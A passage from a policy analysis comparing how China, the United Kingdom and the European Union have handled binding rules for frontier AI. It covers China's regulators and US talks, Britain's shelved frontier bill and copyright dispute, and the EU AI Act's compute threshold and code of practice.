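The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written most of China's binding AI rules. According to Asia Society, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The CAC requires testing before release, as many Western safety groups would like, but its tests mainly check how a chatbot handles politically sensitive questions rather than the dangers those groups worry about. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. This increase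 suggests it is not trying to hold the industry back, although the figures don't show how many applicants it turned away or discouraged.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can already block a chatbot for discussing Tiananmen, so it could also block one for explaining how to make a pathogen. Sheehan reports that over the past two years the CAC's subordinate bodies have begun to work on cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents. In September 2025 its standards committee and its cyber emergency centre published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is not binding, but the committee is using it to plan new technical standards. Selectorate theory predicted that a small-coalition government might test thoroughly and publish little. So far the CAC fits the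 prediction about publishing better than the one about testing, because it does not yet test for catastrophic risks as carefully as it tests for political ones.

The NDRC, the economic planning agency, pushes policy in the opposite direction. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the leadership apparently told it, without a public announcement, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Sheehan has heard that one of its deputy heads runs a working group to do this but could not confirm it. The NDRC also leads "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, and oversees a data agency that took over some of the CAC's powers in 2023. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. Allison's theory predicts this kind of bargaining between departments.

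The industry ministry wants factories to use AI, and its research institutes test products and write standards. The science ministry led AI policy in 2017 but has since lost influence. It pushed early for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but the industry ministry took the lead when these became a regulation in 2025. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad, but Asia Society finds that it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other ministries.

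The two security ministries say little in public about frontier AI. A May 2026 essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is one clue to the views of the state security ministry, China's main foreign intelligence service. Foreign scholars generally regard this think tank as part of the ministry. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model. The essay was timed for Donald Trump's visit and was partly diplomacy, but the think tank probably wouldn't have published a view that the ministry strongly opposed.

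The army has its own route to Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission. Since 2018 the commission has stationed small groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an to look for commercial technology that the army can use. These groups seem to have kept working through the purges, even after Liu Guozhi, a former head of the commission's science arm, fell from favour. Like the Pentagon, the army wants new technology quickly, but it has an additional reason for caution. The Party cares above all that the army obeys it, and weapons that act unpredictably would threaten that obedience. It is unclear whether this worries the generals as much as falling behind the Americans does.

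### Confidence, growth and control

These bodies debate policy in private, but several researchers have tried to explain the pattern in how their policies have changed. The Carnegie Endowment, which divides the years since 2017 into four periods, argues that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak.

| Period | How leaders saw China's AI | Economic growth | Policy |
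|---|---|---|---|
| **2017 to early 2020** | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| **2020 to late 2022** | Level with the US or ahead | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology firms; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| **Late 2022 to early 2025** | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules; delay to a general AI law |
| **Since early 2025** | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Rapid adoption, with closer control of leading developers |

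The theory is plausible, but of its two causes, only leaders' view of China's technological position predicts policy in both periods. Carnegie says that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but in the first period the economy grew steadily while leaders thought China was behind, and they left AI mostly alone. The crackdown then began in 2020, the weakest year for growth in decades. Growth therefore predicts policy in neither period, unless leaders were already expecting the recovery of 2021 when they began the crackdown.

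Four periods are also very few for testing a theory with two causes. A more ordinary explanation for the first period is that governments seldom regulate a technology before many people use it. The recommendation algorithms that the CAC regulated were already selecting news for hundreds of millions of Chinese people by 2022.

### The 2023 rules and the missing AI law

The rules on generative AI are the best-documented case of Chinese officials backing down. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a strict draft in April 2023 and a less strict final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July.

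| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Developers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| **Forbidden output** | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| **Models the public can't use** | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
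| **Issued by** | The CAC | The CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies |

Between the draft and the final text, Chinese scholars held discussions and published articles proposing specific changes, while large companies lobbied quietly. Baidu, which had released its chatbot to a limited group a month before the draft appeared, was particularly active. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the final text reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. One of the scholars, Zhang Linghan, used a Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," as the title of an analysis.

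The sequence of draft, complaint and change suggests that the companies had influence, and it is better evidence than most of what is available on China. But the leadership may already have decided to give the companies what they wanted. On 28 April, while the CAC was still collecting comments, the Politburo called for more attention to developing general-purpose AI, as well as to preventing its risks. The leadership also badly wanted new sources of growth, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent that June.

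The CAC lost on the strictest wording but kept registration, its most important power. If their arguments made the difference, the companies and scholars were a decisive constituency in part of their dispute with a powerful regulator. The exemption matters most for catastrophic risk, because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without passing the CAC's tests, and a loss of control could begin during training or internal use.

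A general AI law would have been the obvious way to close that gap. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required permits for the types of AI on a high-risk list, which would have been closer to licensing dangerous systems than anything China has now.

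DeepSeek's success had restored leaders' confidence early in 2025, so dropping the law is some evidence against the idea that they tighten control when they feel confident. They did tighten some controls that year, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content. Economic weakness may have mattered more this time. Ministries may also have preferred to keep their existing powers, which a single law might have redistributed.

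### Companies and chips

Chinese technology companies have to be careful how they press their case. In 2020 officials halted the stock market flotation of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. By February 2025 Xi was meeting business leaders again, including Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. The leadership wants China to lead in AI and relies on private companies to get there, so the companies have some structural power even if they never make a threat.

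Official attention brings companies restrictions as well as benefits. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen the company's would-be investors and have told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they may know state secrets. By protecting know-how, these restrictions resemble the security measures that would reduce catastrophic risk, but they do not secure the weights of DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can download.

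Around the start of 2025, 16 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments similar to those made by companies from several countries in Seoul in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that developers once had considerable freedom to set their own frontier safety policies but may now hesitate to depart from what they believe the Party wants. If so, a developer that wanted to slow down would need to know that Beijing approved, and a signal from Beijing could quickly change the whole industry's behaviour.

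Companies disagree most clearly over chips. Huawei designs AI chips and gains customers when Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's. DeepSeek needs as much computing power as it can get. Alibaba has both interests, because it trains models and designs its own chips. In 2025, developers that wanted the best available hardware lost this dispute. The CAC questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip.

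Huawei's side won, but it is hard to say that Huawei was the reason. Xi had promoted self-sufficiency in chips for years, and American export controls made dependence on Nvidia look dangerous whatever Huawei said. After Trump allowed H200 sales, Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Until that month, Chinese companies could rent better chips in foreign data centres, which would also have reduced orders.

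China's pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips lowers catastrophic risk at first and raises it later. While Chinese chips are worse than American ones, refusing American chips slows the training of Chinese models. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States will no longer be able to enforce a limit on training by withholding its own. Nobody in Beijing seems to have chosen the policy because of either effect.

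### Local governments, jobs and unrest

Provincial leaders have strong reasons to back AI, because they compete for promotion partly by attracting investment and showing they can carry out national campaigns. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, responded to AI+ by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. Local governments and state companies rushed to install DeepSeek's models in 2025, although many were deep in debt.

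This resembles Shirk's account of reform-era politics. A national AI campaign gives provincial officials, some of whom sit on the Central Committee, projects and subsidies to hand out. A frontier testing regime would give them nothing to hand out, but they have little reason to oppose one, since most only use models rather than train them. They would probably object if testing delayed the cheap open models their projects depend on.

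Workers have no independent organisation through which to object, because the official trade union federation answers to the Party and the government bans any other. Leaders still worry about unrest. The government abandoned its Covid lockdown policy shortly after protests against it in November 2022, and in 2023 it temporarily stopped publishing youth unemployment figures after they reached a record high.

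So far this fear has probably favoured lighter regulation, because leaders hoped that AI companies would revive the economy. It could favour stricter regulation if AI began to destroy jobs quickly. The government would then probably slow automation in particular occupations or pay people who lost their jobs, much as it paid some laid-off workers in the 1990s. Neither response would require anyone to test a frontier model. Even these responses are uncertain, since Baidu's driverless taxis kept running in Wuhan after a taxi company asked officials to restrict them in 2024.

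### The scientists behind the safety association

A small group of scientists and former officials has argued most consistently for action on catastrophic risk. It includes Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. In February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

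Foreign pressure helped those who wanted a Chinese AI safety institute. In 2024, before the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of these institutes, people involved in international AI policy told China that it would need one to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, ministries then competed to control the institute. They eventually settled for an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC, which let the government join the international discussion without choosing between the domestic competitors.

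The compromise left CnAISDA without the power to test models, although some of its members do test them. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a role in global talks. They note that one member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI and may be there to speak for industrial development.

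The scientists do seem to have changed what leaders talk about, but they have not yet been decisive on a rule that developers or planners opposed. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Singer and colleagues suggested that the CnAISDA group might have influenced Xi's speech, and proposed testing this by whether the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July led to concrete commitments. The conference produced an action plan for global governance and a Chinese proposal for a new international AI organisation. The revised safety framework followed in September, but China did not introduce compulsory testing for catastrophic risks.

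Their proposals cover several of the six measures. Yao and other scientists have signed statements with Western colleagues calling for red lines that AI systems should never cross. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed that China and the United States exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks Washington had defined alone. Cai also warned against using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Even sympathetic Chinese experts may therefore resist controls on model weights that American safety groups consider essential.

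### What the talks with Washington reveal

In May 2024 the foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America led the Chinese delegation to the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva, with the technical agencies attending in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations. The talks led to no specific project or joint statement.

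When the two governments tried again in 2026, the lead went to He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who runs trade negotiations with the United States and used to head the NDRC. The Chinese side discussed AI with Bessent in New York on 20 September, during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, the commerce ministry said the AI dialogue came under the economic and trade mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

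He Lifeng has more authority over domestic policy than a foreign ministry department does, but choosing him doesn't necessarily mean that economic planners have taken AI away from the diplomats. Trump had put his treasury secretary, Bessent, in charge, and He Lifeng was already Bessent's usual counterpart, so the choice may reflect Washington's decision as much as Beijing's preferences. Analysts at Fudan University give the practical reason that the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of working together.

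The talks have produced more than those of 2024. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides would also use the dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He Lifeng can agree to share them, but the CAC and its technical bodies would have to do most of the work, and they answer to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. If the CAC and those bodies attended future sessions, that would be a better sign of serious intent than another statement by the leaders.

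The military promise depends even more on one person. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. Xi can commit the Chinese army to that because he chairs the commission that commands it, whereas a trade negotiator or diplomat could not. But because the commitment rests on his word, he could drop it as easily as he made it, and foreigners have no way to check whether the army is keeping it.

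## United Kingdom: ministers, security agencies and Parliament

In July 2024 Keir Starmer's new government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Labour had just won a majority of about 170 in the House of Commons, so it could have passed almost any law it wanted. By December 2026 the government had not published a draft, and the business secretary was arguing against having such a law.

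### What happened to the promise

Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, was vaguer, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The list of bills published with the speech included none on AI.

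| Date | Prime minister | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Starmer | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, says a bill in 2025 will make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding |
| **February 2025** | Starmer | Ministers postpone the bill, reportedly to stay close to the Trump administration |
| **June 2025** | Starmer | Kyle plans a broader bill that also covers copyright, at least a year away |
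| **May 2026** | Starmer | A new King's Speech leaves out an AI bill |
| **December 2026** | Burnham | Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejects a frontier AI law |

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and did not revive the bill. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, without a general election, and abolished the technology secretary's department. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

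Burnham then came under more pressure to act. In late November hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, probably using AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

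Burnham responded with money and diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept when Britain hosts the G20 in Manchester in November 2027. Under two of them, developers would report incidents quickly and have independent experts check their risk management. Britain could require both at home, much as the 2024 promise implied. The law that Burnham did promise to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is aimed mainly at organisations that hackers attack, not at frontier developers.

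### Access, growth and Washington

Reynolds's main argument is that developers might withhold their newest models from a country that regulated them. Let G be the benefit of a law if developers comply, L the loss if they withhold their models, and q the chance that they do. The law is worth having if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

If L is four times G, the law makes sense only if q is below 20 per cent. No minister has published an estimate of q, and developers have an interest in making q look high.

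The chance that developers would leave Britain also depends on what the law requires. They already report serious incidents to California, so they would be unlikely to leave over a duty to send the same report to the British government. A power to block releases would be more likely to drive them away. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory testing, which Constantin reports he also rejected, than against transparency. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

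Going without a law doesn't guarantee access either. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, British users lost access to them, although Britain had done nothing to provoke the restriction. A month later, the Commons science committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

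The Treasury wants growth so that it can pay for public services without raising taxes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. Most of this would come from ordinary businesses using AI, so a testing law would threaten it only if the law delayed or prevented access to models. The growth argument has still influenced what ministers put before Parliament. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the May 2026 programme included powers for businesses to test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reports that it also included a stronger duty on regulators to promote growth.

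American technology companies promised Britain £31 billion of investment during Trump's state visit in September 2025, much of it for data centres. Fear of losing this money is a fairly weak reason to avoid a frontier AI law, because a law on models sold in Britain need not affect data centres there.

The timing of the first delay suggests that Washington influenced it. Between November 2024 and February 2025 the companies' commercial interests barely changed, but Trump took office. That February, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, and within two weeks the *Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill. Staying close to the United States did not earn Britain lasting goodwill, and in December 2025 Washington suspended a technology agreement between the two countries over disputes that included food standards and a tax on digital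 companies.

Britain also has no large frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. This has made ministers more cautious about regulation, because they have no domestic alternative to foreign suppliers. By Olson's logic, it should have made regulation easier, because the companies that would bear the cost are mostly foreign and employ few British voters.

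### From AI safety to AI security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Sunak thought it too early for binding rules and wanted the state to understand the models first. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models, but the agreement had no legal force.

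Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The change suited the Trump administration, which associated "AI safety" with censorship and left-wing politics.

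The new name probably helped protect the institute's budget and its access to models. The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, and the latest Budget set aside £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that will go to the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But the institute had money and access before 2025, and Labour might have kept funding it under any name.

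After the change, the institute kept its research on loss of control but dropped its work on discrimination, which mattered more to unions and civil-liberties groups than to people worried about catastrophe. Dropping it may still hurt those worried about catastrophe, because organisations that get nothing from the institute have little reason to defend it. Kyle's plan to make the institute independent of ministers also lapsed with the bill.

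The institute's success in getting early access to American models has become an argument against the law that would have strengthened it. Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator could put that access at risk. The business committee draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that voluntary cooperation can neither guarantee access nor make a company act when its safety assessment differs from the government's. The lack of statutory powers to obtain models is second on the committee's list of ten gaps in British law.

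Britain's security chiefs have not settled the question. The week before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. The two may not disagree, because testing could become the norm without a law. If Metreweli did want a legal duty, the business department has so far prevailed over MI6.

### Why musicians had more leverage

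The government met much stiffer resistance over copyright. In December 2024 it proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Existing law allows such copying without permission only for non-commercial research. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and national newspapers carried the same campaign message on their front pages.

Campaigners then turned to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which concerned matters such as health records and digital identity and which ministers wanted passed quickly. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords, where no party has a majority, backed one version by 272 votes to 125 in May 2025. The bill went back and forth for weeks as the Commons removed the requirement and the Lords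 put it back.

The Lords gave way in June, so the final act contains no duty of disclosure. It does require the government to report on copyright and AI and to assess the economic effects of its proposals. The campaigners' larger victory came in March 2026, when ministers said the opt-out plan was no longer their preferred choice. Creative workers and publishers were decisive in blocking the exception that AI companies wanted, but they did not secure a duty of disclosure.

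The creative industries had several advantages over safety campaigners. They employ about 2.4 million people and contribute some £124 billion a year to the economy, so they could also argue on grounds of economic growth. Newspapers publicised the cause because they had their own copyright to protect. The most important advantage was probably that the law already protected musicians, so they only had to prevent a change, and peers can delay a bill that the government wants. Safety campaigners need ministers to introduce a new law, which peers can't easily make them do.

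The copyright fight may also have hurt the frontier bill, because Kyle decided in June 2025 to deal with both subjects in one law. That tied a measure affecting a few developers to a bitter political dispute.

### The campaign on superintelligence

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its *Campaign Statement* makes a smaller demand, that the government keep its promise of binding regulation. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff members did most of the recruiting, and nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed up.

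The analysis comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and it recommends giving ControlAI more money. Its own comparisons suggest that signatures are a poor predictor of whether a law will pass. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed one in 2008. Zero Hour, a later climate campaign, has 246 supporters in Parliament but has not yet secured a law.

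ControlAI has been good at getting its subject discussed, and the Lords have debated it twice. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 colleagues used the same tactic as Kidron, proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. That is a fair objection to relying on such a power alone, but a weaker one if the dangerous system is running in a British data centre.

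Sobel introduced a separate bill on 8 September to ban the development and use of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that backbenchers' bills get so little parliamentary time that they very rarely become law.

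Supporters have adopted the language of security too. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control (Browne (2026)). Burnham now warns about AI that builds itself without human control, which is close to ControlAI's main concern. The group may have influenced his position, since it briefed the prime minister's office, but AISI's warning and the recent cyberattacks are at least as likely to have done so.

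### A majority in the hands of a few ministers

A government with a majority of about 170 loses a vote only if some 85 of its own MPs join a united opposition. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 are MPs, and those come from several parties. An MP also risks much less by signing a statement than by defying the party leadership.

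Government MPs can force ministers to change policy when they care enough. In the summer of 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs backed an attempt to block cuts to disability benefits, and Starmer abandoned the main cuts. Those MPs were hearing from constituents who stood to lose money within months. Few MPs can expect to lose their seats over the testing of frontier AI models, so the prime minister and a handful of colleagues decide that policy.

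This makes it hard to say who defeated the frontier bill. Ministers never published it, so no developer had to beat it in a vote. The evidence points to two foreign influences, first the Trump administration and later the fear of losing access to American models, which is a form of structural power. Alignment with Washington explains less since June 2026, when the US government began testing models itself, although it still urges other countries not to create AI regulators.

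The same concentration of power means the policy could change quickly. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. If an AI disaster persuaded Burnham that Britain needed a frontier law, the Commons could probably move almost as fast. But ministers would then have little time to consult anyone beyond the institute and the companies whose models it tests.

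## European Union: member states, the Commission and Parliament

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. British ministers promised this kind of law and then dropped it. The EU duties have so far survived attempts by national governments, companies and the Trump administration to weaken or delay them.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. It regulated uses of AI, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 exposed a weakness in this approach, because one model can serve thousands of uses and the firms that build products on it can't see how its developer trained it. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of all foundation models,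 then the usual term for general-purpose models.

### The revolt of November 2023

Parliament still had to agree on a text with the Council, where national ministers sit. By late October 2023 the negotiators were close to a compromise that reserved the stricter duties for the most powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* notes that these duties would have fallen mostly on non-European companies, and that Parliament had given up its plan to cover every foundation model.

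On 10 November France and Germany asked the negotiators to drop the approach, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, said the law's chances had then looked like "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Italy then joined France and Germany in proposing "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and the EU would create sanctions only after systematic breaches. A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the proposal was "a declaration of war".

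France, Germany and Italy needed only one ally to block a law in the Council. Any four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can do so, and these three represent about 47 per cent. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) expected no majority in the Council for binding rules on AI models.

Two start-ups had lobbied hard for this. Mistral, in Paris, was seven months old. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022 and had called for more regulation while in office. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its lobbying papers argued that the EU should regulate applications of AI but not the models, and the German government adopted this argument. That is fairly good evidence of influence, although the German economy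 ministry had its own motive. An internal memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage.

The start-ups' complaint about costs was weaker. Hacker (2023), a law professor who favoured binding rules, cited a study that estimated that compliance would cost roughly 1 per cent as much as developing a model somewhat smaller than GPT-4. A company with 22 employees might reasonably worry more about the paperwork and revealing trade secrets than about that expense.

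Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 37-hour final round of talks, according to *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023).

| | Models covered | Duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parliament, June 2023** | All foundation models | Binding | Fines |
| **France, Germany and Italy, November 2023** | All foundation models | Codes of conduct | None at first |
| **Final act** | Transparency for nearly all; risk management for the most powerful | Binding | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue |

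Corporate Europe Observatory says that the start-ups and Big Tech "captured" the process. Both start-ups were content with the result, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the act "perfectly manageable". But the three governments had asked for no binding duties and no initial sanctions, and both requests failed. Their revolt also wasn't the reason the stricter duties were limited to powerful models. Parliament had already conceded that, perhaps because of lobbying that began in the summer. The revolt probably did more to remove other obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, and to secure an exemption for open-source models. This exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, so it has limited relevance to catastrophic risk.

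American companies may have benefited most. People involved in the talks told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that these companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Two months later Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Nobody has shown that the two firms planned this during the negotiations, but the French and German governments would have found it harder to fight for Microsoft than for a French or German start-up.

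### What the threshold covers

The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, just over. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that a larger one is harmless.

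The AI Act requires developers above the threshold to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties cover transparency, but only part of what is needed for security. The act doesn't require developers to get a licence or have a government test their models before release.

Few models were above the threshold at first. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 in early 2024, but this was an undercount, since *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also lists Inflection-2 and, as a probable case, Google's Gemini Ultra. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the duties will apply to many more developers, and they probably already apply to Mistral. A start-up that accepted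 the threshold in 2023 because it was too small to be affected may have agreed to worse terms than it realised.

### The military exclusion

Governments won more completely on defence. The Commission's first draft already excluded AI systems made solely for military purposes. The Council extended the exclusion to defence more broadly and to national security, and applied it to private contractors as well as public bodies. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported in January 2025 that France had led the push for a broad exclusion in closed Council meetings, with support from several other governments, including Italy and Hungary. Parliament had wanted a narrower exclusion. According to Agence Europe, the Council "seemed to have the upper hand" on the last day of the talks.

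This fight was easier for the governments than the one over foundation models because they were defending their own armies and intelligence services, EU treaties already leave national security to member states, and no industry stood to lose. Their opponents were mainly civil-liberties groups and members of Parliament.

The exclusion leaves autonomous weapons, battlefield planning tools and intelligence agencies' hacking systems outside the act. It applies to systems built with a model, not to the model itself, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to European businesses and to an army still has to assess the model's risks for the civilian market. But a model built solely for an army or a spy agency would probably escape every duty in the act. A government might also be tempted to describe a police system as a matter of national security, and challenging that would usually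 require a lawsuit.

### Writing the code of practice

The act states the duties in general terms, so the Commission needed a document that set out what developers should do. It appointed 13 independent experts, who began drafting a voluntary code of practice in September 2024 with comments from some 1,000 participants, as Euronews (2025) reported. Signing and following the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the law, while those that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way.

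Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a process that favoured the developers. According to the campaign group, developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could speak only if they had reserved a slot. They could also submit questions in advance and react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

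The most important dispute for catastrophic risk was over which dangers every developer must assess. The second draft put systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, on a compulsory list and other risks on an optional one. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the optional list, and in the third draft it did, while loss of control stayed on the compulsory list. Civil society participants protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that moving discrimination left fundamental rights in the code for information only.

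Companies also won softer wording on copyright, where a ban on certain infringing uses became a duty to make "reasonable efforts". A participant from an AI governance non-profit said companies had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Developers seem to have used most of their influence on rules about training data and discrimination, which could lead to many lawsuits, and less on rules about catastrophic risk, many of which they already claimed to follow.

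Their main leverage was the option of not signing. A code that no major developer accepted would have embarrassed the Commission, and Meta threatened early on to stay out. The US government also sent a letter in April 2025 calling the code too burdensome. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that, near the end, the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access to the text.

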